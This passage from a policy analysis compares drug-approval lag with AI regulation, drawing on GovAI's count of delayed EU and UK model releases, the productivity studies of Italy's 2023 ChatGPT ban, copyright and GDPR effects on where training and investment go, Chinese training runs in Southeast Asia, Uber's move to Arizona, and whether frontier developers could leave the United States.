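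Withdrawals did become more common. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a government audit found that 1.56% of drugs approved in 1993–96 were later withdrawn, compared with 5.34% of those approved in 1997–2000. The FDA approves only a few dozen new drugs a year, so a handful of withdrawals could account for the change. Still, there was little reason to hurry some approvals. Mibefradil, a heart drug withdrawn because of dangerous interactions with other medicines, was the ninth of its type on the American market. Public Citizen pointed out that several FDA advisers had voted against it.

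Deadlines may create their own problems if reviewers rush to meet them. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need a severe warning. FDA staff replied that the study had misclassified some drugs and that the pattern wasn't statistically significant in the agency's own data. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and stood by the finding, and a 2012 study also found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Abiri argues that fixed timetables make regulation faster, but they can also rush the last and perhaps most difficult part of a review. These studies don't show that faster reviews did more harm than good overall.

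The Covid-19 vaccines are an extreme case of the value of speed. Mulligan (2022), in the published version of *Peltzman Revisited*, found that their accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because it helped the whole economy as well as people's health. Before the vaccines were available, many people turned to unproven treatments that the FDA didn't control. Opponents of AI rules fear a similar substitution, in which people who can't get a carefully tested product use a less carefully tested one. The effect would probably be weaker for an ordinary drug, because a pandemic makes people unusually desperate.

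Mulligan's other example is generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. Half of the generics approved in 2015 had waited 42 months or more. A long review is harder to justify for a generic than for a new drug, because doctors already have years of experience with the original. Making approval easier after 2017 brought in more competitors and lowered prices. It also reduced the reward for inventing new drugs, but Mulligan found that consumers gained more than they lost.

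### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The harm from a drug falls mostly on the people who take it, though thalidomide also harmed babies and the overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Gieringer could therefore reasonably propose letting adults buy unapproved drugs after a clear warning. But a frontier AI model can harm people who never used it. Someone in one country could use a model to attack a hospital's computers in another, and neither a warning label nor a ban on the model in the hospital's own country would protect its patients.

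Waiting protects a country much less from AI than it did from thalidomide. A tablet sold in Germany couldn't deform a baby in Ohio unless somebody brought it there. If a developer releases a dangerous AI model abroad first, a cautious country can still learn from what goes wrong, but it may also be harmed. The drug comparison works better for harm to a model's own users, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

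Drugs are also easier to recall than some AI models. Britain could accept lighter tests before sale partly because it could withdraw a drug later, though withdrawal worked imperfectly. One of Tierney's constituents said he was still getting practolol in June 1976, almost a year after its withdrawal from general use. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can't be withdrawn at all once people have copies. In the formula, H could therefore be far larger than for a drug, which strengthens the case for testing before release. But q may be small, because AI has no established equivalent of a clinical trial. Developers also keep changing their models, while an approved drug remains the same molecule. And an FDA-style decision at the point of sale would come too late if a model caused harm inside the company that built it.

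Some researchers still think that AI could use a version of drug approval. Carpenter, who led the study of FDA deadlines, has examined the idea with Carson Ezell. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering a system requiring official approval for frontier models. Because effective approval isn't possible yet, the paper makes seven recommendations for preparing the system, three of them urgent. Without that preparation, developers could face delays like those under the 1962 drug law, while regulators relied on tests much less likely than drug tests to detect danger.

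## Late AI releases in Europe and Britain

Europeans get some AI models later than Americans do, and opponents of strict rules often cite these delays. The delays resemble the American drug lag, except that Europe is now the cautious side. In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a count of the delays.

### GovAI's count

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers counted a release as delayed if it reached the EU or Britain later than the United States, or never arrived. They then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

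| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that came late or not at all | 11% | 7% |
| The same share for Meta alone | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delays to the most capable model of the time | 71 days, for the Claude 3 Opus web app | none |

The researchers found 68 cases of late or absent launches. This total seems to add the two markets together, since 11% of 375 releases is about 41 and 7% is about 26. A model that came late to both markets would then count twice, so as few as 41 different models may have been affected. Across both markets, about 9% of the 750 possible launches were late or absent.

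GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that wasn't ready. The other three cases fall in neither group.

The headline rates combine models that arrived late with models that never arrived. Wardell's comparison of British and American drugs separated the two, and most of Britain's advantage came from drugs that Americans couldn't buy at all. Europeans have lost much less if most of their roughly 41 cases were short delays than if most were models that never arrived.

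The only delay to a leading model was fairly mild. Claude 3 Opus ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, while European consumers waited 71 days to use it on Anthropic's website. But European and American software developers could build products with it from the same day. By comparison, drugs that reached Britain before the United States in the 1960s arrived an average of 2.8 years earlier. A delay of the same length matters more in AI, though, because a new model can lose its lead within months.

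Delays also became rarer. GovAI found none in the first five months of 2026 among models that companies released to the public. It suggests this was because developers had grown from research groups into commercial companies, with legal teams and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had clarified how privacy law applies to language models.

### Why privacy law gets more of the blame than the AI Act

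GovAI names data protection law as the main regulatory barrier, especially where developers train on personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other regulation had delayed a release. That is partly because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten of the study's 96 months, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026. Companies can prepare for a law before it applies, but delays became rarer as the Act's duties approached.

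Features that used images, audio or live video also met greater barriers than text did. Meta, for example, kept a version of its Llama model that could handle images, audio and video out of Europe, and blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and America. Privacy law would explain the difference, because a face or a voice can identify a person by itself. If companies had neglected Europe or hadn't finished translating their products, text features should have been held back at least as much. The evidence isn't conclusive, because image and voice features are also newer, and a company might introduce them gradually for technical reasons.

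A comparison between the EU and Britain also suggests that privacy law contributed to the delays. Britain kept the GDPR nearly unchanged after it left the EU, yet it had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. For example, Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU four months after Britain because Google postponed the EU launch after the Irish Data Protection Commission raised concerns.

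Britain is the control here, as in the drug studies, but it differs from the EU in more than enforcement. It has fewer languages, and neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest technology platforms, applies there. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap between 7% and 11%.

About 26 of the 68 cases, or nearly two in five, were delays in Britain, where the EU's AI Act has no force. The Act could have caused them only if companies treated Europe as a single region and held back British launches because of an EU rule.

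A better study would add a control country outside Europe and the United States, because all four companies are American and might launch at home first regardless of the law. If a model reached Japan and Canada as late as it reached Germany, European law would be a poor explanation. A habit of launching at home first can't explain two existing cases, though. Google launched AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, in America in May 2024. It was extending them to more than 100 countries while Europeans still saw only links, as CEPA found by running the same search in Brussels and Washington. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that the summaries reached Europe nine months after America, and at first only eight EU countries. It also reports that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe.

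### Whether companies delay for the reasons they give

Many European policymakers suspect that American companies hold products back to make a political point and undermine new rules, according to CEPA. The companies reply that they are being prudent and cite the GDPR, the DMA and the AI Act. A company can have both motives, since it has more reason to postpone a launch that worries its lawyers if the delay also helps its lobbying.

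The companies' own explanations are weak evidence, because a developer that wants a law changed has more to gain from blaming it for a delay than from admitting that its product wasn't ready. In early October 2024, OpenAI released an advanced voice mode for ChatGPT in Britain but not in the EU, and reportedly attributed the decision to the AI Act. Press reports pointed to the Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that this ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions, so it was unclear whether it applied to a general voice assistant. The ban also didn't take effect until February 2025. On 22 October, with the law unchanged, OpenAI announced that it would release the feature across the EU. Its lawyers may have needed the time to satisfy themselves that the feature complied, or the law may never have been the obstacle.

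Cases like this matter for GovAI's count because the public record of why a company delayed a release is often just the company's own statement. Errors are therefore more likely to exaggerate the role of regulation than to hide it. Still, regulation would remain the main cause in at least half of the 68 cases unless 23 or more of the 56 attributions to it were wrong. That many errors seem unlikely, though the cases aren't independent, since one misleading statement could cover several models in two markets.

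Meta's reasons for delaying releases are the hardest to judge. In May 2024 it sent more than two billion notifications telling Europeans that it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they filled in a form to object. It paused the plan when the Irish regulator said it would violate the GDPR, and called the regulator's decision "a step backwards for European innovation". The AI chatbots in its messaging apps reached the EU 18 months after America, according to TechRepublic. Meta has more at stake under privacy law than Anthropic does, because it owns social networks full of personal data. It has also campaigned against the rules, and drafted an open letter, signed by more than 50 companies, asking for clearer ones. Its high rate of delays could reflect either the legal risk or the campaign. For the training plan, at least, the regulator's objection is much better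 evidence that the law caused the delay than Meta's complaint is, because the regulator had no interest in making the law look obstructive.

Early 2026 would have been a good time for companies to delay products to influence lawmakers, because EU institutions were debating whether to loosen the GDPR for AI developers and the AI Act's enforcement powers were about to begin. Yet GovAI found no delays among the models publicly released in those months. Five months of releases from four companies is a small sample, but it is some evidence against political pressure as a general explanation for delays.

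Some European officials accept a short lag so that products can be checked. Věra Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work on the GDPR, said companies could introduce new technology in Europe "maybe, one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else". CEPA expects most companies to comply in the end because the European market is too lucrative to ignore. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute reports that John Lidiard, one of GovAI's authors, wants policymakers to take delays into account when they design AI rules. Policymakers could do so and still keep a rule whose benefits justified the wait.

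### Late arrivals since the AI Act gained its powers

The AI Act could still cause delays. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that GovAI's researchers cautioned that enforcement might create new barriers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the Commission can now demand an evaluation of a model before its European release, and can fine a company just for refusing to provide information or blocking an evaluation. A developer might postpone a European launch until the evaluation is over.

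The companies' public reaction was mild. OpenAI said it had worked closely with the European Commission on the Act, and Google said it was dedicated to meeting all the rules that apply. The Commission plans to try technical talks with developers first and use its formal powers when talks aren't enough, according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

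Some of the most prominent delays in 2026 have had causes other than data or safety constraints. In June, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that EU customers wouldn't get its new AI assistant when its iPhone and iPad software came out later in the year. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires it to let rival assistants work with its devices.

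Apple still planned to offer the assistant on Macs in the EU. The DMA can explain the difference, because its duties cover Apple's phone and tablet software but not its Mac software. The difference can't come from language, privacy law or the AI Act, which are the same for European owners of Macs and iPhones. The comparison doesn't show whether Apple was unable to comply or preferred not to, because a company that wanted to turn its customers against the DMA would also withhold the product on iPhones and release it on Macs. According to Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026), Apple said it had offered a version for the EU that limited the data assistants could reach, and that the Commission had accepted none of its proposals.

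American security policy has also kept models from Europeans. OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States in June 2026, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Anthropic shut off all access to two models because it couldn't reliably comply with an American restriction on foreign nationals. GovAI identifies them as Fable, which had been widely available, and the version of Mythos that Anthropic offered to selected organisations. GovAI thinks American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

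Anthropic's withdrawal would be easy to miss in a study of release lags, because Americans lost the models too and no gap opened between the two markets. This is another example of the echo effect from the drug studies.

European authorities have also had to wait for models that the public can't use. The EU asked for access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency received a later version, Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic's selected partners did. This wait shouldn't count as an effect of European caution, since the EU was asking for the model.

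### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. ChatGPT returned to Italy in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

The suspension created a natural experiment, an event that affects one group but not a similar one. Italian programmers suddenly lost ChatGPT, while programmers in neighbouring countries kept it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared four working days before the ban with four after it, and used Austria, France and Spain as control countries. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

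**Effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (controls after − controls before)**

The second bracket removes changes that affected all four countries, such as people winding down before Easter.

On an average day, about 23% of the users did some productive work on the site. The ban changed that figure by 0.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Italians became less likely to close an "issue" (a listed bug or task). But less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have been slowing these programmers down with wrong answers they couldn't spot, or distracting them.

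The same two economists had reached a very different result a year earlier. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that programmers who belonged to a company or other organisation became about 50% less likely to publish finished software in the first two business days of the ban, and then recovered. That version studied fewer people and measured a rare event, since only about 2.4% of these programmers published anything on a given day. The 2024 paper replaces it, so the 50% figure is no longer a good estimate of the ban's effect.

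Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over a much longer period:

| Study | GitHub users | Control countries | Period | Main result for output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | over 8,000 | Austria, France | two business days before and after | 50% fewer software releases, then recovery |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | four working days before and after | no overall change |
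| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | eight weeks before, four during, four after | 6.4% lower |

Bonabi and colleagues also found that Italians took up new programming languages 8.4% less during the ban, and reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more once ChatGPT returned. They argue that four days is too short to see such effects, because programmers plan, write and test software over weeks. That could explain why only the longer study found an overall loss. The results for beginners also differ. They gained the most output from ChatGPT in the longer study but did better without it in the shorter one. The longer study is probably the better guide to the effect of a month's ban, although unrelated events, such as the French pension strikes that spring, had more time to affect its four-month comparison.

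Many Italians looked for a way round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky used the behaviour of people elsewhere in the EU to estimate how Italians would have behaved without the ban. Italian searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index on the first working day, and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entrances to a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor connections hardly changed. A search shows only interest, and the economists had no daily figures for VPN use. Many employers also block such tools. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether workarounds or a switch to other AI tools had distorted their results, and concluded that any effect was small.

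Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN weakened the ban, but they were still using the same developer's product, so no work or business moved to a less careful rival. Programmers who wanted an alternative could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Bard as an alternative, but Google hadn't yet opened it to EU users.

### Why these delays are not evidence of relocation

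GovAI's data show when a model reached each market, but not where the developer trained it or where its researchers worked. The same four companies built the models that reached Europe on time and those that arrived late. When a company launches a service in Europe 71 days after launching it in the United States, it has already finished the development.

In the drug studies, economists could show that work had relocated because they also tracked factories and first human trials, both of which moved abroad. American drug companies had a reason to work elsewhere because they faced the strict law at home, whereas the AI companies in GovAI's study faced stricter privacy enforcement in a foreign market and could respond by selling there later. Moving a laboratory wouldn't have helped the AI companies, since they would still have had to satisfy European regulators before serving European users.

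Italy's suspension is an even clearer example because it stopped the service altogether. OpenAI addressed the authority's concerns and restored the service within a month, rather than abandoning the Italian market or waiting for the authority to give in.

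## Whether training and companies move when rules tighten

Companies have moved training runs, road tests and head offices in response to rules, but most of those rules had little to do with safety.

### Copyright and the place of training

Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where someone makes a copy usually decides whether the copy is legal. Training involves a lot of copying, because a developer has to download, clean and store text or images before using them. If the computers are in Virginia, American law applies to those copies, even if the developer and the photographer who took the images are both British.

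Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the London company Stability AI, claiming that it had copied Getty's photographs to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. In 2023 Stability asked the High Court to throw out the training claim, arguing that no training had taken place in Britain. The judge saw strong support for Stability's account but let the claim continue, partly because some of the company's staff and contractors worked in Britain, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that by the trial in 2025, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in Britain and dropped the claim. In its closing submissions, Getty complained that no witness from Stability could give clear evidence about the training process, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

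Getty still argued that the trained model was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into Britain. The court rejected this in November 2025. It held that a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could in principle be an infringing copy, but that Stability's weights contained no copies of Getty's photographs, according to AIPPI's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. If it wins, training abroad will protect developers from British copyright law much less than it does now.

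Large developers told the British government that they train their general-purpose models abroad, usually in the United States, according to its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The accompanying impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports no known frontier training in British data centres and concludes that current law "effectively prohibits" training such models in Britain. But people in Britain still help to develop frontier models, and this work added about £2 billion to the economy in 2024. They can design a model in London and copy the training material in a data centre abroad.

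Britain may never have had much frontier training to lose, even though this looks like relocation. The impact assessment reports that British companies' share of the world's "notable" AI models fell from around 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24 and zero in 2025. Copyright law didn't become stricter over that period, and Parliament loosened it slightly in 2014 by allowing researchers to mine copyrighted works for non-commercial purposes. Copyright may still explain part of the decline, because the same law could have become a greater obstacle as models needed more data. The assessment also mentions energy costs and the availability of computing power.

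A permissive copyright law may help a country attract training, but it doesn't seem to be enough. Japan and Singapore both have broad copyright exceptions for training, and Onward named them among the places developers prefer. If copyright largely determined where developers train, a lot of frontier training should have moved there, but most of it takes place in the United States and China. American law isn't clearly permissive either. Developers there rely on "fair use", a defence that courts judge case by case, and copyright owners have reportedly brought more than 70 AI cases.

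About a third of British AI start-ups say they are considering relocation, according to a survey that the UK government cites. Over 25% of these firms gave better funding or a larger market as a reason, and over 10% mentioned regulation. If the share mentioning regulation is close to 10%, only about one in thirty British AI start-ups is considering leaving because of regulation of any kind, and fewer will probably move.

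Small companies are less able than large ones to escape copyright law by training abroad. Many British start-ups adapt an existing model to a particular use by training it further on specialised data, and the UK government thinks they would find it harder than large developers to do this training abroad. American drug companies followed a similar pattern after 1962. The large ones already had foreign factories, but the small ones had to find partners.

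The developers who train in America have chosen a country where they expect copyright law to be more lenient, but that doesn't make it a less careful place to build AI. When the British government issued its report, California's frontier safety law, SB 53, was already in force, and Britain had no equivalent. The British case is therefore evidence that a data constraint can influence where training happens, but not that it leads to less careful training.

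### Copyright rules that apply wherever a model was trained

The EU AI Act is meant to remove the incentive to train abroad. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes honoring copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says this duty applies regardless of where the training took place, so that no developer can gain an advantage in Europe by following lower standards elsewhere.

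The Act may be less effective than this suggests. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself, and lawyers disagree about how far the EU can regulate copying that was legal where it happened. When the UK government considered a similar rule, it called the EU's approach untested and worried that developers might respond by delaying their models or keeping them out of Britain. But it noted in its impact assessment that developers hadn't withdrawn from the EU over the Act's transparency requirements. A rule that applies to models sold in a market, wherever they were trained, therefore gives developers less reason to move their training but more reason to delay launching there.

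In July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, in its case against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) describes it as the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can lead to copyright liability in Germany. The judgment is not final, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

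The Munich judges applied German law to Suno's service but American law to its training, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *German court’s AI ruling ‘remarkable’*. They also found that Suno had obtained its training data illegally, for example by bypassing the copy protection on streaming services. The ruling means a developer can face a European court for training done abroad. Training in a country with looser copyright law would still be an advantage, because a court following the same reasoning would judge the training by that country's law.

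Britain may be giving up on attracting AI training. Pinsent Masons' *The UK AI policy pivot signalled by new copyright reports* (2026) inferred from official documents that the government now cares more about British companies building on models trained elsewhere. The government had originally preferred an opt-out copyright exception like the EU's, but only 3% of respondents to its consultation supported it.

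### What privacy law did to investment and apps

Economists have measured the effects of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, much more carefully than those of copyright. Their studies cover digital companies other than frontier AI developers in the years around May 2018, when the law took effect.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares investment in European and American technology start-ups. After GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6% relative to America, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. These effects are large, but the study covers only the first few months, when investors were probably most uncertain about the law.

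The comparison also can't distinguish investment that moved to America from investment that never happened. Suppose investors put $100 million a month into each region, then move $10 million from Europe to America. Europe now receives $90 million and America $110 million, a gap of $20 million. If the investors had withheld the $10 million instead, the gap would be $10 million. Relocation therefore makes the law look twice as harmful to European investment as it was, because it also raises investment in America, the control group.

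*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that GDPR led about a third of the apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones. It also estimated that, in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the value they got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

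These apps disappeared instead of moving to another country. The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, so an app developer in Berlin gained little by moving to Boston if it still wanted European users. It could comply, stop serving Europeans or close the app.

A third study, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), measured computing directly, using seven years of records from a large cloud provider. European companies reduced the data they stored by 26% and the computing they used to process it by 15%, relative to similar American companies. The study mainly covered ordinary businesses using less data, so it offers little evidence about where an AI developer would put a training run.

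Together the three studies are good evidence that data rules can reduce investment and output. None of them found that the lost activity moved to companies that took less care of people's data, so they are weak evidence of leakage.

### Chinese training runs in Southeast Asia

US export restrictions on chips are the clearest case of frontier training moving in response to a rule. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could generally still rent the same chips in a third country.

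In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described how one Chinese company did this. Four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Together the drives held 80 terabytes of training data. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers planned to train a model there and take it back to China.

Much larger companies did the same. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese companies. Training abroad had increased since April, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the restrictions, was an exception and trained in China.

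The companies moved only their computing abroad and kept their head offices, most of their researchers and their main customers in China. Because Chinese law restricts the export of personal data, they still had to do some of the later training in China to adapt models to local customers. The drug companies of the 1970s similarly moved their first human trials abroad but kept most of their research spending in America.

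These cases show that frontier training can move despite its size. A developer can rent a foreign data centre within months if one with the right chips already exists. But the Chinese companies had an unusually strong reason to go. The American rule denied them the best chips at home, whereas a typical safety rule requires a developer to test its model, publish documents or wait. A developer would accept far more trouble and expense to get chips than to avoid writing a safety report.

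Malaysia and Singapore were laxer only in that the chips were available there. Both relied on voluntary AI guidelines at the time, but nobody has shown that the Chinese developers went there to avoid safety tests. The developers still needed to pass China's security assessment before offering their models to the Chinese public. The chip rule restricted who could use certain hardware, however carefully they used it, so escaping it didn't in itself make the work more dangerous. For American officials who consider Chinese AI a threat, the move was still harmful because it helped Chinese developers.

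In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have made it harder to move AI work abroad by limiting chip exports to most countries, including Malaysia. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. How much work moves therefore depends partly on whether a government is willing to extend its rules to the places where the work might go.

An American developer would gain much less by renting servers in Malaysia to avoid California's SB 53, because that law applies to the developer whichever data centre it uses.

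### Uber's self-driving cars in Arizona

Self-driving cars are closer to the case that opponents of strict AI rules have in mind, because the rule concerned safety and the company moved somewhere with fewer requirements.

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the $150 permit that California required for testing such cars. Twenty other companies already had the permit. Permit holders had to train their test drivers, report crashes, and publish each year how often drivers took over from the software. Uber argued that it didn't need a permit because a person sat behind the wheel and supervised the car. A week later the state cancelled the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, and the next day Uber put them on trucks to Arizona.

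Arizona didn't require companies to get a special permit for test cars with a driver or to report on their tests. Its governor, Doug Ducey, had ordered state agencies in 2015 to support self-driving cars. He now welcomed Uber and criticised California's bureaucracy.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. Its software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle, and discarded her earlier path each time the classification changed. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds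 before impact, it waited another second before responding, because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

The driver was supposed to step in, but she had been watching a television programme on her phone. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one about five months earlier.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as factors Herzberg's crossing the road outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of the tests by Arizona's transport department. The board recommended that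 Arizona require companies to apply before testing and to submit a plan for managing the risks.

This gives some support to the view that lighter rules contributed to the death. California's rules might have helped by requiring Uber to disclose how often its drivers intervened. *The New York Times* reported a few days after the crash that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between driver interventions in Arizona. Waymo, Google's sister company, had averaged about 5,600 miles in California. Waymo's figure was public because California required it, while Uber's came from internal documents. An Arizona official who had seen such a difference might have asked questions.

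But California's rules might not have prevented the crash either. The state didn't inspect a company's software before giving it a permit, so it probably wouldn't have noticed the delay in braking or the trouble with pedestrians. Waymo also tested in Arizona under the same light rules and had a much better record. Uber had returned to California after getting a permit in March 2017, a year before the crash, and could have tested more of its cars there. By the time Herzberg died, the permit dispute no longer explained why Uber was testing in Arizona, although the lighter rules may still have attracted it, along with the dry weather and wide roads.

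For about three months, Uber's move was a real example of leakage. But it was unusually easy, because sixteen cars fit on a few trucks and a company can test them on almost any road. To move, a frontier developer would need a data centre with many thousands of the latest chips, enough electricity to run them, and a government willing to let it leave.

### Whether American developers could leave the country

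*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a blog post by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the federal government could easily stop a frontier developer from moving abroad, and probably would. To escape American control completely, the company would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights.

Advanced chips fall under export controls that the president can change without asking Congress, and moving them out of the United States counts as an export even without a sale. Smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier developer would need millions. The developer couldn't easily buy replacements abroad, because the United States could threaten to deny American equipment and software to any manufacturer that supplied the chips.

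The president could stop the money and the weights from leaving by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that allows the government to block transactions in response to an unusual foreign threat. Any large international bank that wanted to keep its American business would then have to refuse the company as a customer. Individual employees could leave, but Redwood Research thinks that what they remember wouldn't be enough for them to compete with the developers that stayed. It concludes that companies can't credibly threaten to leave to prevent regulation.

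One objection is that the same government has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China and has supported large American data centres in the Gulf. If it puts business first in those cases, it might do so again. Redwood Research replies that chip sales bring profits to American companies and can be stopped later, whereas a developer that has left is hard to bring back. This is convincing for a sudden departure, but less so for a company that builds each new data centre abroad, with official approval, until most of its computing is outside the country. Redwood expects a political backlash in that case too, but a government that had approved every step would find it awkward to object.

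The legal argument is weakest for model weights. The rule that the Trump administration dropped in May 2025 would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Without it, the government would have to rely more on emergency powers. The emergency law exempts "informational materials", and a developer could argue that weights qualify. That exemption helped TikTok and its users defeat a ban in court in 2020. Courts have also limited the president's use of the law to impose tariffs, though Redwood Research considers that ruling a separate issue because tariffs are taxes. But federal restrictions on who may use a model can already be powerful, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 shows.

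A company could also move its legal seat to another country and keep renting American data centres. The government would have less reason to stop this, but the company would gain little because whoever controls its computers could still impose conditions on it.

The post's argument is narrower than its title suggests, because it covers only departures from the United States. Most of the binding safety rules for American developers come from states, and the federal government would not stop a company from moving from California to Texas. The argument also doesn't rule out substitution, because researchers can still resign and join a foreign rival. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral, the best-known French developer, without moving any American company. But if the post is right about the chips and the money, even a strict federal law would cause little relocation, and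 opponents of the law would have to argue instead that foreign rivals would catch up.

### Threats to leave and what companies then did

Technology companies have often warned that they might leave the EU or California. Their later behaviour is better evidence than the warnings:

| Company | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | In early 2022 it told investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it couldn't send data to the United States | It stayed, even after a €1.2 billion fine over those transfers in May 2023 |
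| OpenAI | In May 2023 Sam Altman said it would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act | Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. It opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich, and signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025 |
| OpenAI | In August 2024 it said that California's bill SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state | Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and OpenAI stayed |
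| OpenAI | In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its executives had discussed leaving California because of opposition to its corporate restructuring | It denied having such plans, and promised the state's attorney general in October that it would stay |
| Tesla | In May 2020 Elon Musk said he would move its headquarters out of California after a county kept its factory closed during the pandemic | It moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021 but kept the factory, and opened an engineering headquarters in California in 2023 |

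Only Tesla left, over a pandemic order, and it moved its headquarters but kept most of its operations in California. The others had good reasons to stay, since Europe has hundreds of millions of customers and a company that leaves California's AI industry risks losing engineers who don't want to move.

Mistral is a useful test of the warnings from European companies. It lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models during the EU's AI Act negotiations, and in 2025 its chief executive joined other business leaders in asking for a delay. But it kept its headquarters in Paris and signed the code of practice in July 2025. Meta refused to sign, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", but kept offering its AI assistant there.

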